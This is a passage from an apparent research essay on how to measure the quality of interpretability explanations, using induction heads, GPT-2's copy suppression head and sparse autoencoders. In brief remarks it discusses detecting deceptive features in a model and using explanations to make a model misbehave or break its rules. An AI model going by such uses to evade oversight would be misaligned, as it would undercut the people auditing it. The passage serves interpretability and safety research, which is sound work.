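The two sides agreed more about enumerative safety, the idea of listing every feature in a model to confirm that none is deceptive. Nanda thought this would require something like 99.9%. Shlegeris doubted there was a single threshold, because the evidence that a model is safe should grow gradually with the share of features explained. Greenblatt thought even a complete explanation might not be enough, since harmful behaviour could arise from interactions between parts that each look harmless. He expected strong evidence that a model *is* deceptive to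 be much easier to find, for example by using an explanation to construct inputs that make it misbehave.

The score a tester needs depends on the claim. A partial explanation can establish that a mechanism exists, because the mechanism is there whatever the unexplained remainder contains. Establishing that a mechanism is absent requires a complete explanation, because the mechanism could be in the remainder.

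### Induction heads

The participants tested their standards on induction heads, which are hypothesized to help the model complete "Durs" with "ley" after "Dursley" has appeared once. Shlegeris denied that induction heads exist, if the term means heads that this hypothesis explains well. He said the hypothesis might be less than 1% of an explanation by his preferred measure.

Nanda thought 1% was far too low and proposed testing this by replacing the heads with Python code that does strict induction and comparing the loss with that of a mean-ablated model. Shlegeris guessed that the code would recover 10–20% of the loss, and Greenblatt said this seemed about right given Redwood Research's earlier results.

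*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that the simplest account of induction recovered 35%, but on an easier test. That figure is a share of the increase in loss, from 0.160 to 0.213, that resulted when the researchers fed the model's two induction heads an unrelated passage. It covers only text where induction tends to help, and the researchers note that recovery is lower over all tokens. The heads also still ran on their own weights, whereas Python code would have to do all the computation itself. The 10–20% figure is a reasonable guess about a harder test, but nobody in the dialogue cited a measurement of it.

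The researchers raised the score to 91% by letting the heads use more of their real inputs, but they weren't satisfied with that version because it was too vague about how several first-layer heads work. More specific versions scored 86% and 89%. They got from 86% to 89% by accounting for a head that usually attends to the previous token but behaves differently around quotation marks, full stops and a few words such as "a" and "to".

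Nanda took induction heads as evidence that models contain more structure than an incomprehensible tangle would. He had not claimed that the heads do nothing else or that their mechanism is simple, so a score of 35% for the simplest account is compatible with his view. The score is also far below what Shlegeris would call an explanation.

Neither score shows whether the explanation adds knowledge beyond a smaller model. The original study of induction heads, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found that they form early in the training of language models of every size with more than one layer. Almost any smaller model would have them too, so even a perfect account of induction would explain something that the large and small models share.

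### The copy suppression head

Nanda's best example of an explained component was the head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes its main role. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again. The head detects this, attends back to "love" in the prompt, and lowers the probability of repeating it, which makes "war" more likely.

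To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They let it use only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly as the next token, and let it only lower the probability of the token it was attending to. They then compared the restricted model's outputs with those of the intact model and of a model with the head's direct effect mean-ablated. They also tried other measures and a stricter test that recalculated the head's attention using only how strongly the model predicted each earlier token as the next one.

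| Test | Measure | Share of the head's effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | KL divergence from the intact model's outputs | 77% |
| Main test | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Main test | Size of the change in loss on each token, ignoring its direction | 45% |
| Stricter test | KL divergence | 25% |
| Stricter test with related words and fitted corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

The 82% and 45% differ because the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. The 82% is an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel out, while the 45% counts them all. A tester who cares about the head's overall usefulness would prefer the 82%, and one who wants to reproduce its behaviour should give more weight to the 45%.

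In the main test, the head's own attention still determines how strongly it acts on the permitted tokens. In the stricter test, the explanation has to supply that strength, and the score drops to 25%. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain precisely when or how strongly the head acts. Nanda's figure of 30–40% for a more specific account lies between their two stricter results.

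They also applied the main test's restrictions to other heads in the last three layers. No other head scored as high, but many scored above 50%. This answers Shlegeris's question about the 50% threshold more precisely than the dialogue did. A head with a different function can score 50% on this test, so only the part of the 77% above that level is evidence for copy suppression in particular.

The remaining errors are partly reassuring. In the improved version of the stricter test, 57 of 6,000 predictions were still far from the intact model's. In 39 of those 57, the head attended most to a capitalised word. This suggested to the researchers that their method had failed to detect copy suppression, rather than that the head was doing something else. If so, the explanation is incomplete mostly because it lacks detail about a correctly identified mechanism. The researchers found similar heads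 in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia models, so this mechanism, too, is probably not a large part of what distinguishes a larger model.

### Whether middling scores misled the field

In *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* (January 2026), Jozdien argues that scores like these gave researchers a false impression of progress. Jozdien recalls a period when many people joined interpretability research with inflated views of how useful their work was. They could explain 40–60% of some behaviour and produce striking findings, but what matters may well lie "in the 99% range or deeper". Jozdien does not think the work was wrong, and says the field has since changed course, partly because other researchers criticised it. Jozdien worries more that AI systems could soon produce such research in bulk, before anyone has a way to distinguish real progress from apparent progress.

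This criticism rests on one writer's recollection, without data on what researchers believed at the time, and it treats Greenblatt's threshold as plausible but doesn't defend it. The scores offer some support. GPT-2 small outperforms an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers 40–60% of the loss from mean ablation, so anyone who took such a score to mean that half of the model was understood was misreading it. But the criticism doesn't apply to every score of 50%, since closing half of the gap between two models on a hard task would be a strong result.

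Commenters on the dialogue disagreed about what to do with the unexplained part. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that scientists should keep investigating it until they reach 99%. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, replied that doing this with existing methods means adding more and more of the model until the circuit is no longer small. He guessed that the last few per cent reflect real messiness in the model, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods. Shah was also not convinced that practical uses require 99%.

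Nanda asked whether an explanation of 20–60% of a behaviour would be impressive if it led to, say, a new way of getting a model to break its rules. Greenblatt said he would be excited by the use, provided the researchers seriously compared their approach with other methods. He would not count the mediocre explanation itself as much evidence, because the value would have come from what someone did with it.

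### Damage from the replacement itself

Low scores can also be misleading. Nanda was unsure whether the unrecovered performance reflects a different algorithm in the model or just clumsy ablation. Shlegeris did not see why the error wouldn't just mean the explanation was wrong in some important way. Nanda answered that every ablation pushes the model somewhat outside its normal states. Averaged activations change the scale on which later layers operate, activations from another input bring in odd information, and one head may rely on another to cancel part of its output.

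*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids zero ablation because of this concern. For the median component in Li and Janson's experiment, using the best constant instead of the mean removed two-thirds of the damage from ablation. Neither replacement carries information about the input, so that part of the damage can't come from lost information.

Ablation can also do too little damage. When McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy a name to the output, later heads partly made up for the loss. Two heads that normally suppress copying had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of this self-repair. If self-repair hides part of a component's importance, the ablated floor is too close to the intact model's performance, and an explanation's errors look larger relative to the gap between the two.

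Unnatural activations do not always lower the score. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural activations with those altered by three common methods, including sparse autoencoders. For all three, the difference between altered and natural activations was larger than the difference between two sets of natural activations, even when the model's behaviour remained accurate. A tester therefore can't assume that unnatural activations caused a shortfall just because they are present.

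Better evidence comes from repeating the test with a gentler replacement. In a circuit test, the tester can set the parts outside the circuit to the constants that give the best performance, instead of to averages. These constants are the same for every input, so any performance they restore can't come from information about the particular input, although they may add a general preference for common answers. In a test of the copy suppression head, researchers kept only one component of the head's input and removed all the variation in the others. Wentworth asked whether they had tried filling those directions with random noise of the usual size. If the noise restores performance, the head needed activations of a normal size rather than the removed information.

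### Retraining around the explanation

Greenblatt was open in principle to another remedy, either retraining the rest of the model around the explanation or fitting a linear map to its output. But the training can supply what the explanation left out, as with the fine-tuning around autoencoders.

The copy suppression study shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a better explanation from the effect of extra fitted numbers. The score on the stricter test rose from 25% to 61% after the researchers made two changes at once. They let the head respond to related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", which makes the explanation more accurate. They also fitted two numbers for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, about 100,000 numbers, to correct the head's attention. They evaluated the result on separate data, so the improvement doesn't come from memorising the test passages. But some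 of it may come from the large table of fitted numbers rather than the better explanation, and the combined score doesn't show how much.

Retraining the explanation has similar risks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews sparse autoencoders trained to preserve the model's outputs instead of its activations. They raise the model's loss less than ordinary sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features. When they are trained only to preserve outputs, though, different random seeds give different features, and the model reaches its outputs through different intermediate computations than the original. The score improves while the explanation becomes a less reliable account of how the model works.

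The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Bushnaq and colleagues report that their decomposition of a model's weights has a better trade-off between loss and the number of active pieces than transcoders do. They point out that they trained the decomposition to reproduce the model's outputs and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations, so part of the advantage may come from the training objective.

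The tester can measure what retraining contributes by giving a null explanation the same retraining. Suppose an explanation recovers 50% of the loss before retraining and 80% afterwards, while a null explanation that only mean-ablates the part recovers 60% after the same retraining. The explanation accounts for 20 of the 40 percentage points that retraining alone could not recover, or half. Without this control, the 80% would look like much better evidence than the original 50%.

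### Errors in several parts at once

An explanation that covers many parts can score badly even if it describes each one fairly well, because the errors combine. The induction-head experiments show this by testing three claims separately and then together: what determines the token a head searches for (the query), what it matches this against (the key), and what it copies (the value). The table gives the share of loss recovered, with the product of the three separate shares added for comparison.

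| Version of the explanation | Query | Key | Value | Product | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 36% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 63% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 77% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| Describes heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
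| Also describes exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 88% | 89% |

In every version, the combined score is within about a point of the product of the separate scores. If the same pattern held elsewhere, ten parts that each recovered 95% would together recover about 60%. It may not hold, since these are six versions of one explanation of a small model. The separate scores are useful either way because they show where an explanation fails. For example, the simplest account was mostly right about what the heads copy but quite wrong about what determines their search.

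The damage from replacing several layers is harder to predict. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and compared the increase in loss with the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone. Replacing an early layer gives the later autoencoders activations unlike those they were trained on, which adds to their errors. With ordinary autoencoders, the joint increase was still well below the sum, especially when few features were active. One likely reason is that the layers carry much of the same information, so several replacements lose the same things. Adding up single-layer results would therefore overestimate the damage, and reporting only the best layer would underestimate it.

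Poduval and colleagues also trained autoencoders only on the part of each layer's activations that a linear map from the previous selected layer could not predict. These autoencoders explained 78% to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary ones. But with enough active features, they preserved the model's predictions better when all four layers were replaced in sequence, and the combined damage was closer to the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone. With the fewest active features, ordinary autoencoders did better.

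A tester can separate errors in the explanation from errors that spread by running the replacement twice. In the first run, every replacement receives activations from the intact model. In the second, each receives the output of the earlier replacements. If the score is good in the first run and poor in the second, the descriptions of the individual layers may be sound even though they don't work together. That is still a failure for anyone who wants to explain the whole model, so the joint score should accompany the separate ones. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, replaced all four MLP layers of their model at once in their comparison with transcoders.

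### Results item by item

Greenblatt objects that a 90% score can't show whether an explanation covers anything specific to GPT-4. This objection applies to averages, but if the tester records which questions each model gets right, the results can show whether the explanation does. The table breaks down the invented results from the start of this section.

| Who is right unaided | Questions | Right with the explanation | Right with the examples |
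|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 34 | 33 | 32 |
| Large model only | 66 | 36 | 24 |
| Smaller model only | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Neither | 94 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 82 | 76 |

The explanation leads the examples by only six questions overall, but by 12 on the questions that only the large model gets right. It trails by six on the rest, mainly on questions that neither model can answer unaided, where right answers have little to do with the large model's knowledge. The 12-question lead is better evidence for the explanation than the totals are, provided the tester planned the breakdown before seeing the results. With enough freedom to choose categories afterwards, a tester could find one in which almost any explanation leads.

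Luck also affects the categories, since the smaller model may have missed some of the 66 questions by chance and the large model may have guessed some of them correctly. To correct for this, the tester can run both models again on those questions. Suppose the smaller model now gets 8 right and the large model gets 58. The explanation then closes (36 − 8) / (58 − 8), or 56%, of the gap on these questions, and the examples close 32%.

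A breakdown of the correct answers can also show that an explanation preserves knowledge the smaller model lacks, even when the replacement test seems to have failed. Suppose an explanation replaces part of the large model, which then gets 40 of the 200 questions right, the same number as the smaller model, so *G* is zero. If 34 of the 40 are questions that the original large model and the smaller model both get right, the explanation has preserved only what they share and adds nothing. If 28 of the 40 are questions that only the original large model gets right, the explanation has preserved a good deal that the smaller model lacks but damaged abilities the two models share, so it may be worth repairing.

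On ordinary text, the items are tokens. McDougall and colleagues sorted token predictions into 100 groups by how much removing the head changed the output. Their account explained 88% of the head's effect in the most affected group, compared with 77% overall. When the effect was measured by the size of the change in loss, the figures were 73% and 45%. On both measures, the account explained more where the head had more effect. To test Nanda's claim about a few crucial places, a tester would instead group tokens by the difference in loss between the large and smaller models, and compute *G* separately for the groups with the largest differences.
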